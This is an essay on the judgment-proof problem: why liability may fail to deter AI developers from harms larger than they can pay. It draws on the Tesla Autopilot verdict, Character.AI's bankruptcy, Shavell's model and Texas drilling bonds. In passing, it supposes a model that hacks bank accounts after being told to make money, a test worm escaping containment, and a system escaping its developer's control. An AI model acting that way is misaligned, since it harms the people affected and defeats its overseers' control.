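# Judgment-proof AI developers and harms too large for liability to deter

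## What liability is meant to do, and what judgment-proof means

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable. The idea comes from the economics of accidents, where the usual examples are hotel fires, oil spills and nuclear plants. The argument about AI developers is that the worst harms their systems might cause would cost far more than the companies could pay, so the threat of being sued cannot make them careful enough. This matters now because in autumn 2026 senior US officials proposed liability as the main tool of AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that making creators liable was the "best way to guarantee safety" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly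 the White House's AI adviser, also preferred existing liability law to new rules.

### One crash and its price

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and struck a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

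McGee settled with the victims, but the case against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025, Reuters reported, a federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million. Of that, $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Singleton Schreiber, the victims' law firm. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had been speeding and had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. It assigned the other 33% to Tesla, for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't intended for and for monitoring their attention poorly. Tesla's share of the losses came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million to punish the company, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

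A plaintiff who wins a verdict may still wait years to be paid. The court entered judgment, ordering Tesla to pay what the jury had awarded, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* warned at once that the award might be reduced or overturned on appeal. Tesla and the victims also disagreed about a deal they had made before the trial. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla read it as capping punitive damages at three times Tesla's own share of the losses, for a total award of $172 million, while the victims read the cap as three times the full losses, which would leave the $243 million intact. In July 2026, more than seven years after the crash, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia were asking the appeals court to void or reduce the award, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

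Suppose a carmaker foresees all of this before any crash. It expects one such accident to cost it $243 million. It could install a camera that watches the driver's eyes and lowers the yearly chance of the accident from 3% to 2%. (These probabilities are invented.) The camera would save the company an average of $2.43 million a year, so a company that cares only about money will install it if it costs less than that per year. If the company expected to pay only its $42.6 million share of the losses, the camera would be worth about $430,000 a year to it. The victims' whole loss of $129 million would justify spending up to $1.29 million a year on the camera. How much care the company takes thus depends on how much it expects to pay, and that expectation can lead it to take precautions even if nobody is ever hurt or goes to court.

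It is hard to say whether Tesla reasoned this way. Michigan Public noted that the company had vastly improved its technology since 2019. Those improvements came before the verdict, so liability could have contributed to them only if Tesla anticipated it, and the wish to sell more cars explains them about as well.

### Compensation, deterrence and the rules that serve them

The relevant law is tort law, which lets people sue those who have wrongfully injured them or damaged their property. It aims to compensate victims after a harm and to deter harm beforehand, through the kind of foresight just described. One payment usually serves both aims, but a public fund could compensate every victim without deterring anyone.

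Compensatory damages compensate for the victim's loss, as far as money can. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and they made up more than four-fifths of the Tesla award.

Courts mainly use two rules to decide who owes damages. Under the negligence rule, a party is liable only if it took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, it is liable for the harm it caused, whether or not it was careful. Care here means anything a party spends or gives up to make harm less likely or smaller. For an AI developer, that could include paying for testing or delaying a release.

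Negligence is the default liability standard in the United States, and it already covers AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of researchers who test a new model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines worldwide and damages property. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions. They say much the same about a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, because the developer could arguably have foreseen the hacking. But they point out that there is little if any case law on general-purpose AI, so nobody knows exactly what care courts will require.

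Strict liability is an exception that courts apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts are reluctant to add to the list, but Van der Merwe and his co-authors think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify.

If a court finds a developer liable for everything, the company pays the damages out of its assets, along with its insurer if it has one. A liability insurer collects a premium and in return pays the damages that the policyholder owes, normally up to a stated maximum. If the insurer can check how careful its customers are, it may charge careless ones more, and the premium then also deters carelessness.

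The company's owners mostly do not pay. Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts. If a company owes $10 billion in damages and has $4 billion, its shares become worthless and the missing $6 billion stays with the victims. (Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a shareholder, such as a parent company, answer for the harm.)

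Bankruptcy is the court procedure for a company that cannot pay its debts. The company sells its assets or reorganises, and its creditors share what there is in the order the law sets. Creditors include people with damages claims as well as lenders and suppliers.

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had more than $50 million in debt and an opening offer of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On 4 November the court approved procedures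 for an auction of all or nearly all the assets, the company said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It is unclear how much of the proceeds the families will receive. The early filings did not address how their lawsuits would be treated, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI incidents.

Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026 and had spent $56.1 million on computing power alone in the first eight months of the year, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings and of press reports on them. It would therefore be a mistake to say that lawsuits ruined the company. The case shows that a company can run out of money for ordinary commercial reasons while claims against it are pending, leaving claimants much less to collect than they would have had two years earlier.

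### Judgment-proof

In everyday legal talk, "judgment-proof" often describes a person who has no assets and so is pointless to sue. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the term more broadly, for any party that cannot pay everything it owes, and economists have largely followed him. By this definition, a company worth $100 billion is judgment-proof if it is liable for $101 billion of harm.

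In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either way the person loses $30,000. The other $70,000 is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who took the risk.

The shortfall can distort two decisions. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cause billions in losses. Because the utility would pay for only a small fraction of the damage, it may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. Shavell uses a formal model in the same article to work out when each happens.

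A judgment-proof party also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else, so the buyer would see that money as wasted. The parties whose victims most need them to be insured may therefore be the least willing to buy insurance, which leaves those victims without full compensation as well as less protected from harm.

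J. S. Summers described the same problem in "The Case of the Disappearing Defendant", published in 1983, the year of Shavell's first draft. His model was simpler and left out insurance. William Landes and Richard Posner wrote about the problem in 1984. For two decades economists used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms, until Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating them in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. They call a defendant "disappearing" if its victims never bring it to court, perhaps because they cannot tell who hurt them, and "judgment-proof" if it is brought to court but cannot pay.

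Lack of money reduces only the liabilities that exceed what a person owns, while a chance of escaping lawsuits reduces all expected liabilities in proportion. Suppose Shavell's person with $30,000 is always sued, and a rich person is sued only three times in ten. For a harm of $100,000, each expects to pay $30,000. For a harm of $20,000, the person with $30,000 pays the full amount, while the rich person expects to pay $6,000.

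AI developers may well be judgment-proof and also escape suit for some of the harm they cause. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that a thief might use an AI system to steal somebody's bank login, and the victim might never find out that AI was involved. The typical remedy when defendants escape suit is punitive damages, which make the cases that reach court expensive enough to cover those that do not. This remedy works only if the defendant has money left after paying compensation, and a judgment-proof defendant has none.

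### Three ranges of harm

Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm, because the ceiling on what it can pay does not affect smaller liabilities.

Harm is payable if the developer's assets and insurance could cover it. The harm from the Tesla crash was payable for a company of Tesla's size. Liability for payable harm can in principle serve both of its purposes, and when it fails, it does so for ordinary reasons: victims do not sue, fault is hard to prove, or the courts take seven years.

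A harm is beyond a developer's means if it exceeds the developer's assets and insurance but leaves the courts working. If a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and its system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $500 million a year, of which the developer would expect to bear $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be worth five times its price to the world but only half its price to the developer. The developer would still have some incentive to take care, since losing $50 billion would ruin it. This is why Van der Merwe and his co-authors claim only that tort law cannot give a company the financial incentive to take *proper* care against harms that exceed its capitalization. But the developer would have no financial reason to reduce the damage if it would still exceed $50 billion,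 for example from $500 billion to $100 billion.

Harm beyond any court is harm after which no one could bring or enforce a claim. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a collapse of the state that runs the courts would also prevent lawsuits. The developer's wealth is irrelevant here, because the developer would never have to pay. Those who run the company would presumably die or suffer with everyone else, which gives them a reason to take care, but the threat of damages doesn't add to that reason. Bessent was talking about harm of this kind when he refused AI companies a "liability shield". Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that his example was a 10% chance of an extinction-level event.

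The amount of harm a company can pay for varies between companies and over time, because it depends on how much money the company has when victims come to collect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that a company may become insolvent before the harm comes to light, and that a solvent company may make itself judgment-proof on purpose by keeping few assets or putting them out of victims' reach.

### The argument in premises

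Stated in full, the argument that liability cannot deter the largest AI harms needs five premises.

1. AI systems could cause harm that exceeds what their developers own, and possibly harm after which no court could act.
2. A developer found liable for such harm pays no more than its assets and insurance, and its shareholders do not owe the rest.
3. Private insurance does not close the gap, because insurers will not sell enough of it or developers will not buy it.
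4. The people who run a developer take less care, or run more risk, when part of the possible harm would fall on others.
5. The care that developers take to avoid payable harms is not enough to prevent the larger ones.

Therefore the threat of being sued cannot, by itself, make AI developers careful enough about the largest harms.

The second premise is more secure than the fourth. It is mostly a matter of law and arithmetic, though a court that pierced the corporate veil or a government that promised to pay could change it. The fourth is a claim about behaviour, and it is less obvious than it looks. Managers may worry about their reputations, their jobs or prison, or may not want to hurt anybody, and then their care would depend much less on the company's balance sheet than Shavell's example suggests.

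The fifth is easy to overlook, but the conclusion does not follow without it. In the example of the escaped worm, the containment that stops a worm from wrecking ten thousand computers might also stop one that could wreck a national power grid. A developer that fears an ordinary lawsuit would then protect against the catastrophe without meaning to. But if preventing the catastrophe takes separate precautions that do nothing to prevent everyday accidents, the threat of an ordinary lawsuit will not make them worth paying for.

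## Economic theory: how limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Shavell's 1986 model expresses mathematically the fourth premise, that people take less care when part of the possible harm would fall on others. In the model, a firm can cause an accident that costs other people L. It spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each additional dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The victims can do nothing to protect themselves. The firm has assets of y, which may be less than L.

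### Deriving the result

Somebody pays for the care and somebody suffers the harm, so society as a whole wants the level of care that makes the total of the two as small as possible:

x + p(x)L

The total of a firm's spending on care and the expected harm is smallest when one more dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by one dollar. Economists call this the efficient level of care. A firm that spends less skips precautions that would reduce expected harm by more than they cost.

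Under strict liability the firm can lose at most y. Suppose it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. It then minimises

x + p(x) · min(y, L)

where min(y, L) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If y is at least as large as L, this is the same sum as society's, and the firm chooses efficient care out of pure self-interest. If y is smaller, avoiding an accident saves the firm only y, so it stops spending sooner. Shavell's Proposition 1 follows: a firm with very few assets takes no care at all, and above some minimum its care rises with its assets.

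The second half of the proposition covers the negligence rule, under which Shavell assumes that the care the law requires, called due care, is the efficient level. A firm that takes due care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability more care only lowers its chance of having to pay. Avoiding liability can be enough of an incentive for a firm to take efficient care even when its assets are smaller than the harm. Below some level of assets, though, carelessness is still cheaper, and the firm takes the same care as it would under strict liability.

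### An illustration in billions of dollars

In this example with invented figures, a firm is about to release an AI system that, with no spending on safety, has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $2,000 billion. Spending x billion dollars on safety lowers the chance to p(x) = 0.02·e^(−x/2), so each additional $1.4 billion or so halves it.

On this curve, a decision-maker should stop spending when the remaining chance of harm equals 2 divided by the amount it has at stake, in billions of dollars. Society has $2,000 billion at stake, so efficient care leaves a chance of 2/2,000, or 0.1%, and costs about $6.0 billion. A firm with $130 billion in assets can lose only that much, so it stops at 2/130, or about 1.5%, after spending about $0.5 billion. The firm spends $5.5 billion less on safety than is efficient, and the expected harm rises from $2 billion to about $31 billion.

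If the harm rises to $20,000 billion, efficient care rises to about $10.6 billion, which leaves a 0.01% chance of harm. The firm with $130 billion takes the same care as before, because its calculation no longer depends on the harm, L. The same would be true if the harm were ten times larger again. Once the harm exceeds what a developer can pay, a larger harm gives it no more reason to be careful, and in this sense liability cannot deter such harms.

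The negligence rule would not induce the firm to take due care when the harm is $2,000 billion. Due care costs the firm $6.0 billion, while the cheapest careless option costs $2.5 billion. That option combines $0.5 billion of safety spending with an expected loss of $2.0 billion (a 1.5% chance of losing its $130 billion in assets). A richer firm would spend more on safety even if it intended to fall short of the standard. The two options cost the same when assets reach about $736 billion, and above that threshold the firm takes due care. For a harm of $20,000 billion, the threshold is ten times higher, at about $7,360 billion.

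### Too much activity and too little insurance

Like Shavell's electric utility, the firm may also go ahead with something it should not do at all. The firm with $130 billion expects the release to cost it $2.5 billion, so it will release any system from which it expects to gain more than that. Even with efficient care, the release would cost society $8 billion in safety spending and expected harm. The firm would therefore release a system worth $5 billion, which should not be released. A system worth $20 billion should be released with efficient care, but this firm would take so little care that the release would cost society $11 billion more than the system is worth.

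The negligence rule is worse than strict liability in this respect, even for firms that can pay for all the harm they cause. A firm that takes due care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. It will therefore go ahead with any project worth more than the $6.0 billion it spends on safety, and victims will bear the remaining $2 billion of expected harm.

Proposition 2 is about insurance. Suppose an insurer offers full cover at a fair price and can see exactly how careful the firm is. The insured firm would take efficient care to keep its premium down, spending $6.0 billion on safety and $2.0 billion on premiums. Uninsured, it expects to pay $2.5 billion, so insurance would leave it $5.5 billion worse off. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm that cannot pay for the full harm never buys insurance voluntarily. A risk-averse firm, which will pay something for certainty, buys full cover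 if its assets are above a critical level and none if they are below it. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover makes matters worse, because the firm then has no reason to spend anything on safety. Laws that make insurance compulsory carry the same risk.

### Cash or the whole business?

All of these results depend on y, and it isn't obvious what y is. A company might own $130 billion in cash and other assets while investors value the business at $965 billion, because they expect large profits later. A gap of this kind is normal for a fast-growing AI developer such as Anthropic. Putting the larger figure into the same formula changes the answer a good deal:

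| Harm ($ billion) | Firm's stake ($ billion) | Care under strict liability ($ billion) | Chance that remains | Care under negligence ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 130 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 965 | 4.5 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 or more | 6.0 | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 20,000 | 130 | 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 965 | 4.5 | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 or more | 10.6 | 0.01% | 10.6 |

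If y is $965 billion, strict liability leads the firm to take most of the efficient level of care against the smaller catastrophe, a $2 trillion harm, and negligence leads it to take the full efficient level. The judgment-proof problem would then be modest even for a harm that large.

Deterrence depends on how much a company's owners would lose, and in bankruptcy they lose its future profits as well as its current assets. A figure that includes both is therefore a better measure of their incentive to take care. Evans and Gilpatric (2017) include the loss of future profits in a model of firms in financial distress. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies their work to AI developers and argues that the basic judgment-proof model is too simple because it counts only current assets.

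A company with a great deal to lose could still leave its victims with very little, because they can collect only what somebody will pay for the business after the disaster. Trout points out that the assets of smaller AI companies are mostly intangible or consist of what their staff know, and that staff in California are free to leave for a competitor because the state voids non-compete clauses. Staff can take their know-how elsewhere if the company fails, so bankruptcy is less frightening for them than for outside shareholders.

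The $965 billion figure may overstate what liability adds. A catastrophe would drive away customers and might lead a government to close the company, whether or not anyone sued. Suppose these effects alone would destroy $835 billion of the $965 billion. Without any liability, the firm would spend $4.2 billion on safety and leave a 0.24% chance of catastrophe. Strict liability would put the remaining $130 billion at stake too, but would lower the chance only to 0.21%, because the owners already stood to lose most of the company's value.

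The negligence rule also loses its advantage in this case. Due care would protect the firm from lawsuits but not from the loss of its customers. The firm would spend $6.0 billion on care and still face a 0.1% chance of losing $835 billion, for an expected cost of $6.8 billion, compared with $6.5 billion if it fell short of the standard. In this example, the firm stops meeting the standard once the accident, apart from any liability, would destroy more than about $540 billion of its value.

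The prospect of future profits can also lead a firm to take less care. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, a firm can go bankrupt from a damages award or from failing to make money, and its level of care depends on which risk is greater. A firm threatened mainly by lawsuits may take even more than efficient care in order to survive. If poor profits are the main threat, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, and the firm takes even less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts. An AI developer that is losing billions of dollars a year and fears being overtaken looks more like the second kind of firm. A high valuation may make its owners desperate to stay in the race, so the $965 billion valuation may be part of the pressure to move quickly.

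So the owners stand to lose more than $130 billion from liability, but probably no more than $965 billion. The choice of figure matters a lot for harms between the two and for harms somewhat above $965 billion. It matters much less for a harm of $20 trillion, because the chance of catastrophe would be about 20 times what it should be even if the owners stood to lose $965 billion.

Trout goes further and concludes that inability to pay is not the main thing distorting AI developers' incentives. Trout had argued the opposite in earlier papers and was surprised by this conclusion. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. The guess seems right, but in Shavell's model, too, a firm that already has its whole $965 billion value at stake would barely react to another $20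 billion, which would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 0.207% to 0.203%. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence for counting a firm's whole value as at stake than for setting the judgment-proof problem aside.

The conclusion also depends on the size of the liability. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests companies against damages of about $20 billion because that is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Trout finds that the largest technology companies could easily pay this amount, while many start-ups could not. The test is sensible for studying what insurance can do, but it is of little use for judging whether companies could pay for a catastrophe a hundred times as expensive.

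### When care comes out of the same pocket

Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce the money available to victims. This suits a driver who pays attention to the road, but an AI developer pays for its safety work in cash. T. Randolph Beard worked out the consequences in 1990, and Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, set the two models side by side. In a simplified version of Beard's, a firm that cannot pay in full minimises

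x + p(x)(y − x)

because after spending x it has only y − x left to lose. Had the firm kept a dollar instead of spending it on care, it would have lost that dollar anyway in the event of an accident. A dollar of care therefore really costs the owners one dollar minus the probability of an accident. Miceli and Segerson call the difference a "subsidy" to care. If it is large enough, a firm that cannot pay for the harm may spend more than the efficient amount.

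This is an exception to Shavell's result, but it matters little for rare catastrophes. If accidents happened half the time, each dollar of care would effectively cost the firm 50 cents. In the AI illustration, the discount is only about 1.5 cents on the dollar. It leads the firm with $130 billion to raise its safety spending from $525 million to $547 million, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1.54% to 1.52%. Only a firm with between about $2,004 billion and $2,006 billion would overspend in this example, by at most about $2 million. Trout, following a later remark by Shavell, also dismisses the effect for catastrophic risks.

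Studies disagree on whether negligence still beats strict liability. Miceli and Segerson find that it does when care costs money, while MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds the reverse. The results differ largely because MacMinn uses a more realistic version of the negligence rule, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan examine in detail. In most economic models, a careless firm pays for every accident it has. In law, it can escape liability for an accident that would have happened even if it had taken due care, so carelessness costs it less than those models imply.

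In the illustration, the firm with $965 billion at stake and a harm of $2,000 billion now chooses carelessness. If it spends $4.5 billion, the chance of catastrophe is 0.21%, but 0.1% would have remained even with due care, so the firm expects to pay in only about half the cases. Carelessness therefore costs it about $5.6 billion in all, less than the $6.0 billion for due care. The threshold for taking due care rises from $736 billion to the full $2,000 billion, the same as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that with other kinds of precaution, negligence can even do worse than strict liability. For AI, this means that the benefit of the negligence rule depends on whether proper testing would have prevented a disaster, which may be very hard to establish afterward.

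*Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) points out that when a firm cannot pay for the harm, a court may get it to take more care by setting a lower standard. The firm with $130 billion ignores a standard that costs $6.0 billion to meet, because carelessness costs it only $2.5 billion. If the standard cost slightly less than $2.5 billion, the firm would meet it, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 1.5% to about 0.6%. But the victims of a firm that met this lower standard would get nothing, and courts would have to adjust the standard to each firm's wealth. The approach also depends on liability dropping abruptly to zero once the firm meets the standard, so it fails if a careless firm can escape paying for accidents that due care would not have prevented.

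### Precautions that make the harm smaller

The precautions discussed so far make a catastrophe less likely. Others, such as lifeboats, limit the damage once something has gone wrong. For an AI developer, this might mean keeping the ability to shut down a system that has escaped its control. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that, for precautions of this kind, limited assets lead to all-or-nothing care instead of too little care.

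A version of the illustration shows why. The chance of catastrophe is fixed at 2%, and spending x billion dollars on safety reduces the harm from $2,000 billion to 2,000·e^(−x/2) billion. Efficient spending is again about $6.0 billion, which reduces the harm to $100 billion. If a firm with $130 billion spends $3 billion, the harm falls to about $446 billion. That is a huge gain for everybody else, but the firm would still lose its entire $130 billion in an accident. The first $5.5 billion of safety spending brings the firm no benefit, because the harm still exceeds what it owns.

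The firm therefore compares the two extremes. If it spends the full $6.0 billion, it also expects to pay $2.0 billion in damages, for a total of $8.0 billion. If it spends nothing, it expects to lose 2% of $130 billion, or $2.6 billion, so it spends nothing. A firm needs about $400 billion in assets before it prefers to spend the full amount. At that point its care is perfectly efficient, even though a careless accident would cost five times what it owns. Under a simple version of negligence that leaves out the causation question, the threshold is about $300 billion.

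This makes the theory's predictions more pessimistic about poor firms and more optimistic about rich ones. If the possible harm were $20,000 billion and the same kind of spending could shrink it to $100 billion, a firm with $965 billion at stake would pay about $10.6 billion to do so. Liability would still motivate the firm to take care despite the size of the worst case, because the firm could reduce the harm to an amount it could pay. The assumption that spending can shrink the harm this much is generous. If nobody knows how to contain a catastrophe once it has begun, the firm cannot buy such a reduction.

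Many firms can both prevent accidents and limit the harm when one happens. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that such a firm, if it has too few assets, will spend nothing on limiting harm. It may also spend too little on prevention, but over a middle range of assets it spends too much, because an accident whose harm is not limited would take everything it has. A developer in this position might test its systems thoroughly before release and still make no serious preparation for a failure. The testing would be genuine, and an outsider who looked only at the testing would think liability was working.

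The kind of precaution also determines whether higher damages help. Suppose the same carelessness sometimes causes a small accident and sometimes an enormous one. Courts could add punitive damages in the small cases to make up for what the firm can't pay in the enormous ones. At most they can take all of the firm's assets after every accident, so this works fully only if those assets are at least as large as the average harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest observe that courts could achieve the same result by charging every defendant the average harm, without needing to know each one's assets. But if the firm can influence how large the accident is, both remedies backfire. Punitive damages on harms the firm could pay for reduce its reward for keeping accidents that small, and a flat charge removes the reward for limiting the damage.

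### Models of AI developers

Few recent models of AI developers cover harms larger than the developer can pay for. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, each of which can pay for extra safety training. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it bargains with its customers over the price and does not capture all the benefit of a safer model. Making the supplier liable for accidents leads to a similar outcome. However, Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks, and no firm in the model runs out of money, so the model covers only harms that firms can pay for.

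*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper of Trout's, argues that making AI developers liable for much more than about $200 billion would probably not make them more careful, and would only make them do less AI development. This is false in the illustration, where raising the amount at stake from $200 billion to $2,000 billion cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, because the invented curve lets the firm halve the risk again for every further $1.4 billion it spends. If developers soon ran out of useful safety work to pay for, extra liability would have little effect on care, and the judgment-proof problem would mostly be one of too much activity. Trout asserts, but does not derive, that spending on such risks responds weakly to extra liability, and nobody knows how quickly safety spending would reduce the risk in reality.

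Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes up harm that would fall on everyone, including the developer. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual work a human can. The winner gets a prize worth V if the system turns out safe, which has probability π, and pays I to deploy it. If the system turns out unsafe, each player suffers a loss of D. When the winner takes everything, the two expected payoffs are:

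Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player suffers the loss D in a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so D cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs $100 billion, the chance of safety is 90%, and a catastrophe would cost each player $2,000 billion. Each player will then deploy for any prize above about $111 billion. But the leader needs about $333 billion to break even once it counts its own expected loss, and the two players together are worse off if the prize is below about $556 billion.

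Unlike Shavell's firm, which ignores the harm it can't pay for, Tan's players ignore a harm they would suffer in full, because they expect to suffer it even if they hold back. If Tan is right, the developers' own fear of dying in a catastrophe would do little to restrain them once a race was under way. The result assumes that a player who holds back faces just as dangerous a deployment by its rival. If holding back made the catastrophe less likely, D would no longer cancel out of the player's decision. Tan also notes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players first choose whether to race, and a large enough catastrophe can deter both from racing.

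Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the player who deploys. Because damages cannot deter a harm beyond the reach of any court, the player would have to deposit the money beforehand and would lose it for deploying a system without a safety certificate. To restore the right incentive, the deposit would have to equal 2D, the combined loss to both players, which is $4,000 billion with the numbers above. Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help. A deposit of $130 billion would raise the prize needed for deployment from $111 billion to about $126 billion, still far short of $556 billion. The developer's limited assets therefore limit the deposit just as they limit ordinary damages.

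Tan gives one reason why even a small deposit might reduce the risk of the largest harms. The same flaw in a system could lead to a survivable disaster or to extinction, and a developer cannot know which when it deploys the system, so anything that makes it fix the flaw protects against both. If so, the fifth premise is doubtful, because care taken to avoid harms the developer can pay for would also reduce the risk of harms it cannot pay for. Tan assumes this link between small and large failures, and it cannot be tested with the model.

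## Statistical studies and experiments: do firms that cannot pay take more risk?

All these models assume that a firm takes less care when it has less to lose. This is hard to test because firms that cannot pay for accidents also differ from richer firms in other ways. A small oil company may spill more than a large one because it has older equipment or less skilled staff, and it might spill just as much if it could pay for all the damage. Economists have therefore looked for laws and court rulings that changed how much firms could lose without otherwise changing the firms.

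### Texas drillers and the bond requirement

The owner of an exhausted oil or gas well is supposed to plug it so that nothing leaks into the groundwater. If the owner goes out of business first, the well becomes an "orphan", and the state either pays to plug it or leaves it open. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to hold a bond, a kind of insurance for environmental costs that the producer cannot cover itself. Before that, Texas had only a partial requirement, dating from 1991.

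Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law's staggered introduction to measure its effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose theirs. For a year, otherwise similar firms operated under different rules.

Many of these firms could not have paid for much damage. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* estimates the expected damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk of polluted groundwater. Two-fifths of the producers took in less than about $86,000 a year. Boomhower says the damage estimate depends on some strong assumptions, but the smallest producers could pay for the damage from an orphan well only if the estimate were far too high.

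When the requirement took effect, small producers left the industry in large numbers, while the largest hardly reacted. The table gives the percentage of producers active before 1997 that left in each year, counted from March to February.

| Producers by size | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 (bond required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
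| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Exits among the smallest firms were already rising in 2001, so the bond did not cause the whole jump. Boomhower's main estimates compare the months just before and after the requirement began. By these estimates, the requirement raised the exit rate across all firms by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10%. There was no such jump in Louisiana, which has a similar industry and did not change its rules.

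The environmental record also improved. Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month in total before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Fewer firms were leaving by then, but the number of orphaned wells per lease they had operated also fell, by about two-thirds among the smallest 80% of firms. The change among the largest 20% was too small to distinguish from zero. Violations of groundwater protection rules fell by a little under a quarter. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), this improvement also came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change.

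These results fit the judgment-proof theory closely, since the firms that changed were the ones that could not have paid. But they do not show that a typical small driller became more careful. Insurers set premiums partly by a firm's safety record, and many of the firms with the worst records left the market. Others sold their leases. In the year of the change, 15.6% of the leases held by the smaller three-fifths of firms passed to a new operator, compared with 9.0% in neighbouring years. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost production stopped. The Texas evidence is therefore closer to Shavell's example of an electric utility that builds a plant it should not build than to a firm that skimps on precautions.

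The Texas data also bear a little on the fifth premise, that care taken against ordinary accidents does not prevent much larger ones. Blowouts, in which a crew loses control of the pressure in a well, are rarer and more dangerous than most rule violations. They fell by about 69% after the law passed, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, with a wide margin of error on the second estimate. If the bond caused the fall, the same financial pressure reduced both minor breaches and serious accidents. But Boomhower could not reliably match the blowout records to individual firms, so the figures cover the whole state and don't show whether the fall came from the small drillers whose incentives had changed.

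### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

A rich company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting its dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. If the subsidiary could not pay, the parent's liability used to depend on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while those in other regions held it liable only if the government could pierce the corporate veil.

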